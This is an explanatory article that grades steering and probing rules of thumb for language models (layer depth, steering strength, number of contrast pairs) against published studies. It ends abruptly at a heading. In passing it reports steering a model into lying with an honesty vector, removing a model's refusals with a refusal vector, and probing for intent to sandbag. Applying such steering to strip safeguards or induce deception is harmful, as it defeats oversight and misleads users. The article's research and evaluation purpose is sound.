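# Testing Practitioners' Rules of Thumb About Language Model Internals Against Published Research

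## What is practitioner folklore about language models, and where does it come from?

Practitioner folklore about language models is advice that the people who run, study and build on these models share and follow without citing a test of it. Most of it concerns settings and wording, such as where inside a model to intervene and how strongly, how many examples to collect first, and how to phrase a request to a chatbot. Such advice is also called a "rule of thumb", and neither name implies that it is wrong. At least one famous piece of folklore started as a joke, while some comes from people with months of hands-on work.

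The rules matter to more than hobbyists because safety researchers use the same tools, for example to make a model refuse harmful requests or to check its internal state for signs of lying.

### Inside the model

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries and the stack has 26 layers. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights it learned in training stay the same.

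Each layer reads a token's current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer an output step converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the model picks the next token, and the cycle repeats. Because each layer adds to what is already there, anything an outsider adds to the stream at layer 15 reaches layer 16 and all the layers after it.

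Models have different numbers of layers, so practitioners often give a layer's position as relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 24 of 32 is at 75% depth.

### Steering, probing and prompting

Steering changes the activations while the model is writing. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Write contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one property. One prompt might begin "Act extremely happy" and its partner "Act extremely sad".
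2. Run the model on both sides of each pair and record the activations.
3. Turn the differences into a direction. The simplest way is to average the activations on each side and subtract: v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻). The result, v, is the steering vector, which some libraries call a control vector.
4. During generation, add that vector to the residual stream at one or more layers.

The fourth step is a single line of arithmetic, which Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) state in *Sweep Less, Steer More* in essentially this form:

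h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation before the change, h′ is the activation after it, and the multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the first side of the pairs, and a negative α toward the second. In a toy model with two numbers per token, happy prompts might average (3, 1) and sad ones (1, 1), which gives v = (2, 0). With α = 1.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (3, 4).

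An example from the programmer Theia Vogel (2024) shows clearly how this changes the text. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, Vogel built an honesty vector for the small open model Mistral-7B and prompted it for an explanation to give the boss after oversleeping because of a party. At a strength of −1.5, the output was a false excuse about a work event that had run late. At −2, the message to the boss was that the sky was green. At +3, the text became a loop about a global pandemic caused by a global pandemic.

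Probing leaves the text alone and only reads. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

The training procedure finds the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Like a steering vector, w is a direction in activation space. In a field guide to steering, the engineer Subhadip Mitra describes the relationship as "Same math, different application", but cautions that a layer where a probe can read a signal may be a poor place to inject one.

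Prompting changes only the input text, not the weights or the computation that turns text into activations. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, makes the same distinction: prompting adapts the inputs, fine-tuning trains the weights, and steering mostly works on the representations in between. The effects can overlap. Vogel got much the same lie from Mistral by telling it to pretend to be untruthful. It was harder to make such a request slightly stronger or weaker, and Vogel wondered whether capitalizing some words would do it.

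The practices also differ in who can use them. Anyone with a chat window can try a prompt, but steering and probing require access to the model's activations, which usually means downloading its weights. The audience for folklore about steering is therefore much smaller and more technical than the audience for folklore about prompting.

### Two guides

Vogel's post introduced repeng, a Python library that trains a control vector in about a minute. Besides honesty, Vogel made vectors for laziness, time travel, being high on psychedelic drugs and loyalty to a car dealership. Vogel took most of the contrast prompts from the research paper behind the method, which a group including authors from the Center for AI Safety had published in October 2023. In the post, Vogel lists how to write good contrast prompts as future work and remarks that "Pretend you're an X person" is such an obvious phrasing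 that it is probably not the best.

Mitra (2026) wrote *Activation Steering in 2026* two years later, after several months of building vectors for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It is a practical guide, with tables of starting layers for four models and typical strengths for seven behaviours, from uncertainty (0.5 to 1.5) to increased refusal (1.5 to 4.0). Some of its advice cites published studies and so is not strictly folklore, but much of the rest comes from Mitra's own trials. For example, Mitra reports "garbage results" from 16 contrast pairs, clear improvement at 32 to 64 and little further gain beyond 128.

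From these two guides and from popular prompting advice comes a fair sample of the lore:

- Start steering at about 75% depth, try five layers either side, and stay out of the first quarter of the stack (Mitra).
- Start at a strength of 1.0. Double it if nothing happens and halve it if the text degrades (Mitra). Vogel's example uses 2, "a good middle-of-the-road value".
- Collect 50 to 100 contrast pairs (Mitra).
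- Make the two sides of a pair differ in exactly one property (Mitra; Vogel words prompts awkwardly for the same reason).
- Steer tone, refusal and length. Do not try to steer factual accuracy or complex reasoning (Mitra).
- To steer two behaviours at once, inject the two vectors at different layers (Mitra, citing earlier work).
- Offer the chatbot a tip.
- Be polite to it, and tell it to take a deep breath.

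The strengths in the second rule are in different units. Vogel's script adds a vector at thirteen layers at once, while Mitra's recipe adds one at a single layer, so a strength of 2 in one guide isn't equivalent to a 2 in the other. Vogel also computes the direction differently, using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the recorded differences vary most.

### Why people rely on untested rules

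Testing takes time and must be repeated for every new project, while a rule of thumb can be used immediately. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and five strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour on one model. They studied five behaviours on three models, so a full sweep of just the multiple-choice part of their study comes to 1,650 runs. When a model writes free text instead of picking an answer, a person or a program must also score the output. Mitra's smaller procedure (five candidate depths, six strengths, 30 test prompts for each strength) takes about two hours on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is not long, but the result covers only one behaviour on one model.

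The answer also becomes dated as new models come out. Vogel worked with the first instruction-tuned release of Mistral-7B. In 2026, Hundia and colleagues experimented on three other models, one of which, Qwen3.5-9B, dates from that year. Anyone who moves to a new model has to repeat the sweep or trust that the old setting carries over.

Research papers often give newcomers little guidance. Mitra complains that every paper tells the reader to choose the right layer "and then hand-waves about how". *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), gives the complaint some support. It found that researchers either took their layers from other studies or picked the ones where probes did best. Those who steer at a single layer usually choose layer 15 or 16 in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Other settings vary widely in the studies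 it lists, from one contrast pair to 10,000 and from a strength of 0.25 to 4. Billa describes practitioners as choosing layers "by trial and error" and calls the middle layer the standard heuristic, which differs from Mitra's 75%.

Papers vary in how fully they explain which layers they steer. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) injects its vectors at the even-numbered layers from 8 to 26 and justifies the choice in one sentence about steering high-level features while keeping lower-level processing stable. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives more detail. The researchers first kept the layers where their two kinds of example separated almost perfectly, then narrowed the range using "early observations" of how stable the model's answers were on a set of mathematics problems. They steered the last 20 or so layers of one 64-layer model and the last 15 of another. A reader could hardly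 repeat the second step from the description. Laboratory habits like these are also a source of folklore, and some are never written down.

Even research meant to replace guesswork can inherit some from earlier work. Hundia and colleagues swept layers 10 to 31 in all three of their models, citing earlier studies that had found layers outside that range less responsive. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so its sweep stopped near 74% depth. Mitra recommends starting with layers 30 to 36 for the same model, but the sweep did not cover most of them.

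### How a default becomes a rule

Practitioner folklore spreads through example code, library defaults, blog guides, forum posts, newsletters, and the prompting guides in model developers' documentation, and its claims often change as people repeat them.

The advice to tip a chatbot is a well-documented case that also goes back to Vogel. In late 2023, Vogel joked online about ChatGPT asking for a tip, as Mauran reported in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, and another user wondered whether a tip would improve the answers. Vogel tried it on a coding request. According to Search Engine Journal, which called the test informal and unscientific, answers were 2% shorter than the baseline when the prompt ruled out a tip, 6% longer for $20 and 11% longer for $200. The test measured only length, and each figure was an average over five responses. Windows Central's report, *ChatGPT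 will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, nevertheless claimed greater accuracy in its headline and attributed the finding to "a new study". The newsletter AI Marketing School then combined tipping with being nice to the model and telling it to take a deep breath, as general advice for getting better work out of language models.

That case began with at least a small test, but the layer setting in repeng had less evidence behind it. Vogel's example script contains the instruction `range(-5, -18, -1)`, which selects the fifth-last to the seventeenth-last layer. The post doesn't explain these numbers, and it didn't need to, because they were settings for a demonstration that worked. The library's page in the Python package index, *representation engineering / control vectors*, opens with the same line. By December 2024, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded 493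 stars and 40 forks (copies that other programmers can develop further) for the project. Simon Willison's link blog (2024) had recommended the post within weeks of the library's creation. *Control vectors as dispositional traits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the technique to general readers with a recipe that begins with choosing two sentences.

People who copy example code tend to copy all of it. A hosted version of repeng by a user called anotherjesse has a default question about being "late for work because party until very late last night". The same words are missing in Vogel's script, where a comment notes that the question comes from the research paper. People copied the error twice, which suggests that nobody looked closely at the line, and a layer range is much easier to overlook than a broken sentence.

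The copied range covers different relative depths in different models. In the 32-layer Mistral-7B, it covers layers 16 to 28, or 50% to 88% depth. The same line covers 75% to 94% in a 64-layer model and 38% to 85% in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B.

*RepEng*, an unsigned article on the software site Starlog, finishes turning the setting into a rule. It says that the library applies its vectors across mid-to-late layers, "typically 40-80% through the model depth", and adds an explanation that Vogel never gave, which is that personality and style emerge in these layers while earlier layers handle syntax. That may be true, but the article cites no test of it. Its sample code also sets the layers to 8, 12 and 16, two of which fall outside the range it recommends for the model it loads.

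## How is a rule of thumb turned into a claim that can be checked and graded?

Most rules of thumb are too vague to test as written. "Collect 50 to 100 contrast pairs" doesn't specify the model, the behaviour, the comparison, or what would count as success, so almost any result could seem to support it. Checking such a rule takes five steps, which a person or an AI system can carry out.

1. Write down the rule in its author's own words, with any conditions attached. Retellings drift, as they did with the tipping advice.
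2. Separate the advice ("do X") from the reason offered for it ("because the model stores Y there"). Either can be right while the other is wrong.
3. Fix the scope, the comparison and the outcome before looking at any results. The scope is the set of models and tasks, the comparison is what people would do otherwise, and the outcome is the measurement that decides the matter.
4. Search for tests in several vocabularies, and log the queries, the databases and the date. For their survey, Wehner and colleagues combined four names for steering and its relatives with three names for the models, searched forward from three early papers, and checked the citations of whatever looked relevant. The wording matters at every level: someone who searches only for "contrast pairs" will miss papers that count "samples" or "labelled rows". If the search comes back empty, the rule is untested, which doesn't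 make it false.
5. Give a verdict and, separately, an evidence grade. The verdict is supported, supported within limits, mixed, contradicted or untested. The grade (high, moderate, low or very low) tells the reader how far to trust the evidence behind it. One small study that agrees with a rule might earn "supported, low", and several large ones that disagree might earn "contradicted, high".

### The rule and the reason for it

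Mitra's advice about layers shows why the second step matters. In *Activation Steering in 2026*, Mitra finds that steering behaviour works best in the last quarter of the model's layers, and explains that these layers encode high-level properties such as intent and style. The advice is simple to test by steering at several depths and scoring the resulting text. The explanation is a claim about where the model represents style, so testing it requires different experiments.

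Knowing where a model represents something isn't enough to decide where to steer it. An example from Gemma-2-9B supports Mitra's caution about readable layers. A signal of intent to sandbag (underperform on purpose) was already readable at layer 4 of 42, but steering before layer 10 almost always damaged the text.

Successful steering doesn't prove much about the model's internals either. Mitra cites a proof from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so a vector that works may not be the direction the model itself uses.

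Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations the model computes at each layer. The advice in a rule of thumb only needs to get the outputs right, but the reason given for it must also match those activations.

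The same two researchers have proposed standards for choosing between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from an awkward case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Their criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, include accuracy, P(x_T | E), which is how probable the explanation E makes the data it was fitted to, and fruitfulness, P(x_I | E), which is the same quantity for data that arrive later. An explanation should also be falsifiable and hard to vary. "Hard to vary" means that no small edit would improve the score

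hv(E) = log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures complexity. Someone who patches "late layers hold style" with an exception for Gemma and another for sandbagging pays for each exception, and the patched version is better only if it fits the data well enough to cover that cost.

These criteria help to choose between explanations. Someone deciding whether to use 50 pairs or 500 instead needs to know how much to trust a finding about what works, and medicine has a well-developed system for judging that.

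### How medicine grades evidence

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An international working group began developing it in 2000, and its users include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Raters use it to rate all the evidence on one outcome together, so the same drug can have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain and very low-certainty evidence that it prolongs life.

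The four levels describe how close the true effect probably is to the estimate. "High" means that raters are very confident the two are close, and "moderate" means that they think the two are probably close but could differ substantially. "Low" means that the true effect may well be substantially different from the estimate, and "very low" means that it probably is.

Randomised trials start with a high rating. Observational studies, in which researchers did not assign the treatment, start with a low one. Raters then look for five problems: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. They lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one.

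Grades can also go up, mostly for observational evidence. This can happen when the effect is large, as when a treatment at least halves a risk, or when the effect grows with the dose. It can also happen when the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. GRADE's guidance gives the example of higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones. The non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients, so a fairer comparison would have shown a wider gap.

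### Translating the reasons

The working group designed GRADE for health care and has not validated it for claims about language models. The translations below adapt it for that purpose and involve judgement.

An experiment starts with a high grade if the researchers vary the thing the rule is about and hold everything else fixed. A comparison between papers that happened to use different settings starts with a low grade. A practitioner's report of what worked, without data, counts as a statement of the rule, not a test of it.

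| Reason to lower the grade | In medicine | For language models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients know who got the real drug | The favoured method gets a tuned strength and its baseline a default |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody knows why | The rule holds in one model and fails in a similar one |
| Indirectness | The trial enrolled adults, but the question is about children | All tests used one model family, or measured a stand-in for behaviour |
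| Imprecision | Few patients, so a wide margin of error | Few behaviours, prompts or random seeds |
| Publication bias | Companies leave failed trials unpublished | Researchers leave out failed runs |

Indirectness needs the most care because activations offer many convenient stand-ins for behaviour. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tested steering with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Choosing each concept's feature by how well it detected the concept, rather than by its existing label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 2. A rule about steering that rested only on detection scores would therefore deserve a lower grade.

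The reasons for raising a grade also apply here. One is a dose-response pattern, such as an effect that grows steadily as researchers add contrast pairs. Another is a bias against the result, as when a method wins even though its rival got more tuning.

### Worked example: how many contrast pairs?

Mitra states the rule as "a sweet spot around 50-100 diverse pairs per behavior", with "garbage results" at 16 and little gain beyond 128. The guide gives no data for the rule, which is based on experience with Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

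The scope, then, is chat models of roughly that size and vectors made by averaging differences. The method has to be part of the scope because others have very different needs. One of the earliest, Activation Addition, uses a single pair, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes. The comparison is between numbers of pairs, each at its own best strength, and the outcome is how much the behaviour changes without ruining the text. Call that change E(n) for n pairs. Mitra's advice then contains two claims:

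- the floor: E(16) < 0.5 × E(64)
- the plateau: E(64) ≥ 0.9 × E(500)

The cut-offs of one half and nine tenths are one interpretation of "garbage" and "didn't help much". Another checker might choose different cut-offs, but should choose them before seeing the results.

The search, on 6 December 2026, consisted of eight queries to the preprint server arXiv on contrast pairs, sample size, data scaling, difference-in-means, refusal and persona. It did not include the wider web, so it may have missed tests published only on blogs.

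Much of what the search found describes common practice without testing it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used about 50 pairs per behaviour, while *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) used up to 1,000 per task. Wehner and colleagues found that most papers up to August 2024 used between 100 and 1,000 samples. They concluded that no general recommendation exists, since the number depends on the model, the concept and the method. Three studies in their survey reported better steering with more samples, but one study of an unsupervised method did not.

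#### The floor

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, including the 9-billion-parameter one that Mitra used. They built vectors from 6 to 144 labelled texts (3 to 72 pairs) and found that plain averaging kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while several trained methods needed more data.

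On the 9B model, their tables show that averaging over the equivalent of 12 pairs raised the overall score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 2. Using all 72 pairs raised it by 0.35, but on a different selection of 50 concepts. The two selections seem about equally hard, because prompting for the concept gained 1.06 on one and 1.03 on the other. As a rough estimate, then, 12 pairs produced about 60% of the effect of 72, which is too much to call the result garbage. On the 2B model, the corresponding gains were 0.03 and 0.22, and the gain of 0.03 is smaller than the typical variation between random draws of examples (0.04). Some of the difference between the two 2B gains may be due to the concepts, because a method that uses no pairs also did worse on the first selection.

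This comparison probably makes small sets look worse than they are, because Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using the full data and kept it for the smaller sets. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that vectors from small sets work best at lower strengths, while larger sets tolerate stronger steering and give better results. If Mitra used a strength suited to a larger set, that could also explain some of the trouble with 16 pairs. Bas and Novak tested only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and their published curve covers one persona, a vegan.

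Results for other methods conflict. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) tried 10 to 350 samples and found very little relation between the number of samples and the quality of the result. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trained vectors on 3 to 72 examples, and the scores generally rose with each increase.

The verdict on the floor is mixed, and the evidence is graded very low. It starts at high because it is experimental, then loses one level for bias because the strength was fixed, one for inconsistency because results differed between the two Gemma models, and one for indirectness because much of it concerns other methods.

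#### The plateau

The most useful behavioural test is in *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a study of reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after pruning, which removes some of their weights. Without steering, one pruned 7B model finished 34.2% of its answers on a set of programming problems. With steering, it finished between 52.9% and 57.6%, whether the researchers used 50 samples per class, 100 or the full set. They judged 50 sufficient, which seems right in practice. But the results don't quite establish the plateau as defined above, because the gain from steering ranged from 18.7 to 23.4 points, so the number of samples could still change the effect by a fifth.

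The largest study of the question measured directions instead of behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits with Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset he computed a reference vector v from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared each subset's vector u with the reference by cosine similarity:

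cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most datasets, the similarity between the subset and reference vectors passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate how well small sets do, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, and at 150 pairs the overlap is 30%. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, which is more than Mitra advises, and used 250 in his own experiments.

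Refusal seems to need fewer examples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 32 harmful prompts that the model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered, and repeated this 100 times. The directions computed from these samples had an average similarity of 0.96 to the reference direction, and the lowest was 0.90.

Two further results support the same conclusion less directly. *AxBench* varied the training data for a learned method from 6 to 144 examples and found that performance levelled off, although at earlier layers it rose with more data. *CASteer* (2025) found that 50 or more pairs gave similar results when removing the cartoon dog Snoopy from an image generator's pictures, but this evidence is very indirect because it doesn't come from a language model.

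The evidence supports the plateau within limits. The grade drops one level for indirectness, since the evidence comes largely from directions, trained methods and a pruned model, and another for imprecision, which makes it low. Publication bias is also a concern, because several of these results are side experiments in papers that introduce a method, and people who introduce a method have an interest in showing that it needs little data. That concern isn't strong enough to lower the grade a third level.

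The verdict on the advice as a whole is "supported within limits, low". Fifty to 100 pairs is a reasonable place to start, but the evidence doesn't show that 16 must fail or that 300 would be a waste.

#### Why more pairs might help

Mitra doesn't explain the numbers, but they may reflect how averaging reduces noise. Suppose each pair's difference is the true direction plus random noise. Averaging over n pairs then shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 16 pairs to 64 halves the noise, while going from 128 to 256 removes only about another tenth of the noise present at 16 pairs. This would match Mitra's experience of large early gains and small later ones, but the curve has no special point at 50 or 128.

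This explanation also predicts that the right number of pairs depends on how well they agree with one another. Braun found that datasets that were easier to steer had pairs whose differences agreed more closely, and their vectors generally settled faster. The claim that averaging makes the direction settle is supported within limits, but its grade is low because nearly all of the evidence comes from one older model. It is less clear whether the last bit of accuracy in the direction affects behaviour, since Braun's vectors from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

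If the explanation is right, it would make more sense to test whether there are enough pairs than to require a fixed number. The test would be to split the pairs in half, compute a vector from each half, and collect more pairs if the two vectors differ substantially.

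## Do the rules for where and how strongly to steer hold up?

Practitioners disagree about where to steer. The settings in Vogel's code and Mitra's guide differ from each other and from the middle layer that many research papers use. In a 32-layer model they compare as follows:

| Source of the advice | Layers steered, of 32 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel's example code | 16 to 28, all at once | 50% to 88% |
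| Mitra's guide | one, starting at 24 and trying 19 to 29 | 75% (59% to 91%) |
| The middle-layer habit | one, layer 16 | 50% |

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) calls steering in the middle layers "common wisdom". Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input words, and features in late layers to words the model is about to write, so people expect to find abstract concepts in the middle.

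The strengths conflict as well, because the added vectors accumulate from layer to layer. Ignoring how the layers react, if the vector had the same length and direction at all thirteen of Vogel's layers, a strength of 2 would add up to 26 vector-lengths by the end of the range, compared with 2 at a single layer. If the thirteen directions were all at right angles to each other, the total would be 2 × √13, or about 7. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by running two versions of each experiment, one with a strength of 1 at each of K layers and one with 1/√K. In the second version, each of thirteen layers would get a strength of about 0.28.

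### A test of the middle layer

Billa tested the middle-layer habit directly, using a technique called the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described on LessWrong in 2020. A model's last step turns the final vector into a score for every token:

scores = W_U · norm(h_L)

Here h_L is the vector after the last layer, norm rescales it, and W_U is the model's output matrix. The vectors at earlier layers have the same number of entries, so the same step works on them. Applying it at layer 10 gives the word the model would write if it stopped there.

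Billa turns this into an accuracy score, A_lin(ℓ), which is the share of prompts for which the top-scoring token at layer ℓ is the right answer. If the layer-20 reading puts the right country first for 26 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of", A_lin(20) is 0.26. These scores are the main part of what Billa calls the Linear Accessibility Profile, which also records how much better a small trained network does at the same layer and how much the output changes after a small random nudge. Computing A_lin requires no training, and Billa estimates that for a 32-layer model it takes about 30 times less compute than trying every layer.

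The score should predict steering because the output step is nearly linear. Adding a direction d to the activations changes the scores by roughly what d would produce if passed through the output step alone. If d alone gives "Paris" a high score, adding it makes "Paris" more likely.

The main experiment used 24 concept families, each a choice between two one-token answers, such as Europe or Asia, solid or liquid, even or odd. Most had about 22 items per answer and four sentence templates. For each family, Billa computed a mean-difference vector at every layer, added it to prompts with the other answer, and measured how much the target token's probability rose. Across five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a family's best A_lin and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. In a separate analysis of five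 broader families, including arithmetic and geography, the correlation across layers within a family was 0.63 to 0.92.

In the demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris. At layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, the completions were identical to the unsteered ones. At layer 22, "Big Ben is located in" continued with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering changed nothing at layer 8 and cleanly redirected the completions at layer 13. Steering failed at the middle layer of both models and worked at 85% and 81% depth, respectively.

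#### How far the result reaches

The headline correlations are high partly because of a floor effect: they include concepts that the logit lens can't read at any layer, which also can't be steered. Among families with a best A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B but stayed at 0.84 or higher on the other three models. Each of these figures comes from 9 to 14 families.

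Depth also accounts for some of the correlation between A_lin and the steering effect. Both rise toward the end of the stack, and controlling for layer number cut the pooled correlation on Gemma-2-2B from 0.78 to 0.51. Always steering at that model's second-to-last layer would have achieved at least 99% of the best possible effect for three of the five broader families, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. So the A_lin profile added only a little to a fixed rule of steering late. The rule can't be to steer as late as possible, though, because the geography vector had almost no effect at the last layer.

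The larger problem is that both the predictor and the outcome are about the next token. This favours late layers, where the model is settling on a word, but most people who steer want to change tone or conduct, which no single token captures. The result was different for refusal, the one behaviour Billa tried. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering worked from the middle layer (8 of 16) onward. For this test, Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

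### Verdicts on the layer rules

In a larger experiment on refusal, steering succeeded more often at a middle layer than at a late one. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strengthening individual sparse-autoencoder features linked to refusal could make the model refuse 10 percentage points more often. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48% depth), 73 of 75 features reached that target. At layer 36 (86% depth), only 54 of 100 did, though the other 46 might have done so at strengths above the test's limit. Even a sweep that began five layers below Mitra's starting range for this model would miss layer 20.

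Using a fixed layer can also make a good vector look bad. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched over layer and strength together and found that the best layer differed between concepts. Many nearby settings worked about equally well for some concepts, but for others a small change in layer or strength ruined the result. They also found a way to narrow the search that takes little compute. Before steering, they measured how well the differences from individual contrast pairs agreed in direction at each layer, using the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement cut the trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40% on average across three model families.

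Even the best layer for steering a concept is best only on average across prompts. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found in *Where to Steer* that the best layer for an individual prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in a 32-layer model and 6.5 layers away in a 40-layer model.

The evidence for the rule **"use the middle layer"** is mixed, and its certainty grade is low. The rule failed for facts in two small models but worked for refusal. The grade drops one level for indirectness, because much of the evidence concerns single tokens in small models, and another for imprecision, because refusal is almost the only behaviour tested.

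**Start at 75% depth and try five layers either side.** This rule is supported within limits, with low confidence. On Gemma-2-2B the sweep would run from about layer 15 to layer 25, which includes the best layer for all five of Billa's broader families (22 to 24). The sweep matters more than the starting point, because the arithmetic answers were still almost invisible to the logit lens at layer 20. Five layers either side covers well over half of a 16-layer model but only about a sixth of a 64-layer one. For refusal, it would make sense to extend the sweep down to the middle layers.

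The rule to **stay out of the first quarter** of a model's layers is supported within limits, with low confidence. Early steering did almost nothing in Billa's experiments, but Gadgil and colleagues found some inputs for which an early layer was best. Mitra's reason for the rule, that early steering breaks the syntax, has less support than the rule itself, because Billa's early interventions on refusal left the text unchanged.

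**One rule is to steer a band of layers at once, as Vogel's code does.** This has not been tested for that band. The nearest evidence is from Louapre, who steered eight features across four layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found only a marginal gain over steering one well-chosen feature.

### Why a strength doesn't carry over

The steering strength α multiplies a vector, so its effect depends on the length of that vector and the size of the activations it is added to, neither of which is standard. Principal component analysis, which Vogel uses, normally returns a direction of length 1, while the length of a mean difference depends on the data. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa's vectors ranged in length from 2.4 for natural versus artificial to 149 for arithmetic. At the same α, the arithmetic vector moves the activations 62 times as far.

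Activation size also changes with depth. Khan and colleagues give a size of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and about 188 at layer 24. They multiply the steering coefficient by this size, so the same grid of coefficients pushes about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24. So much of the output at that layer was degenerate that they left it out of their main analysis.

They blame the extra steering strength, which is plausible, but did not repeat the test at layer 24 with a smaller grid. The steering was equally strong at both layers relative to the activations, so something else about late layers may have contributed.

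In the plain recipe, h′ = h + αv with a vector of fixed length, growing activations have the opposite effect. For a vector of length 1, a coefficient of 2 is 2.7% of an activation of size 75 and 1.1% of one of size 188, so the push gets weaker relative to the activation with depth. A reader who copies a coefficient without knowing which convention it belongs to can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

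Mitra's starting value of 1.0 has a natural meaning for mean-difference vectors. Since v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻), adding v to the average negative activation gives the average positive one. A strength of 1.0 has no such meaning for vectors of length 1. Billa's London-to-Paris steering worked at 1.0. Mitra gives 1.0 to 2.0 as the typical range for reducing refusal, but 0.5 was enough to remove refusal from the small Llama model, and the model's text became repetitive at 2.0 and above.

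### Half the typical activation

Measuring steering strength as a share of the activations should make strengths easier to compare, and Louapre proposes a specific share. The proposal comes from an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower, using a single feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the original 2024 demonstration, Anthropic amplified one sparse-autoencoder feature until its model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation.

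In this model, the size of the activations is roughly equal to the layer number, or about 15 at layer 15. Louapre varied the coefficient of a length-1 vector from 0 to about 14 and had another model grade the answers to 50 prompts for mention of the tower, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Below 5, almost nothing changed. Between 5 and 10, the answers began to mention the tower, but relevance and fluency dropped sharply. Above 10, the output turned into strings such as "E E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower. The best combined score was at 8.5, about 57% of the typical activation size.

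Even this best setting scored only 0.44 on a combined scale from 0 to 2 across 400 further prompts, while telling the model to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67. The best coefficient also depended on the question. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but it didn't clearly mention the tower when asked for business ideas. At 11, it included the tower in its business ideas but answered "Who are you?" with gibberish.

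The experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that no single fraction can suit every feature. Among features added at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the coefficient needed for the same rise in refusals varied fivefold, from 2 to 10. They measured the smallest coefficient that worked, not the best one, so the experiment doesn't directly test Louapre's figure.

The verdict on steering at half the typical activation is "supported within limits, very low". The grade drops two levels for imprecision, because the figure rests on one feature at one layer, and another for indirectness, because most people steer with contrast pairs instead of sparse-autoencoder features. Half the typical activation is a sensible centre for a first sweep when nothing else is known about a model. Louapre claims no more than this, and stresses that the workable range was narrow.

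### Does more strength give more effect?

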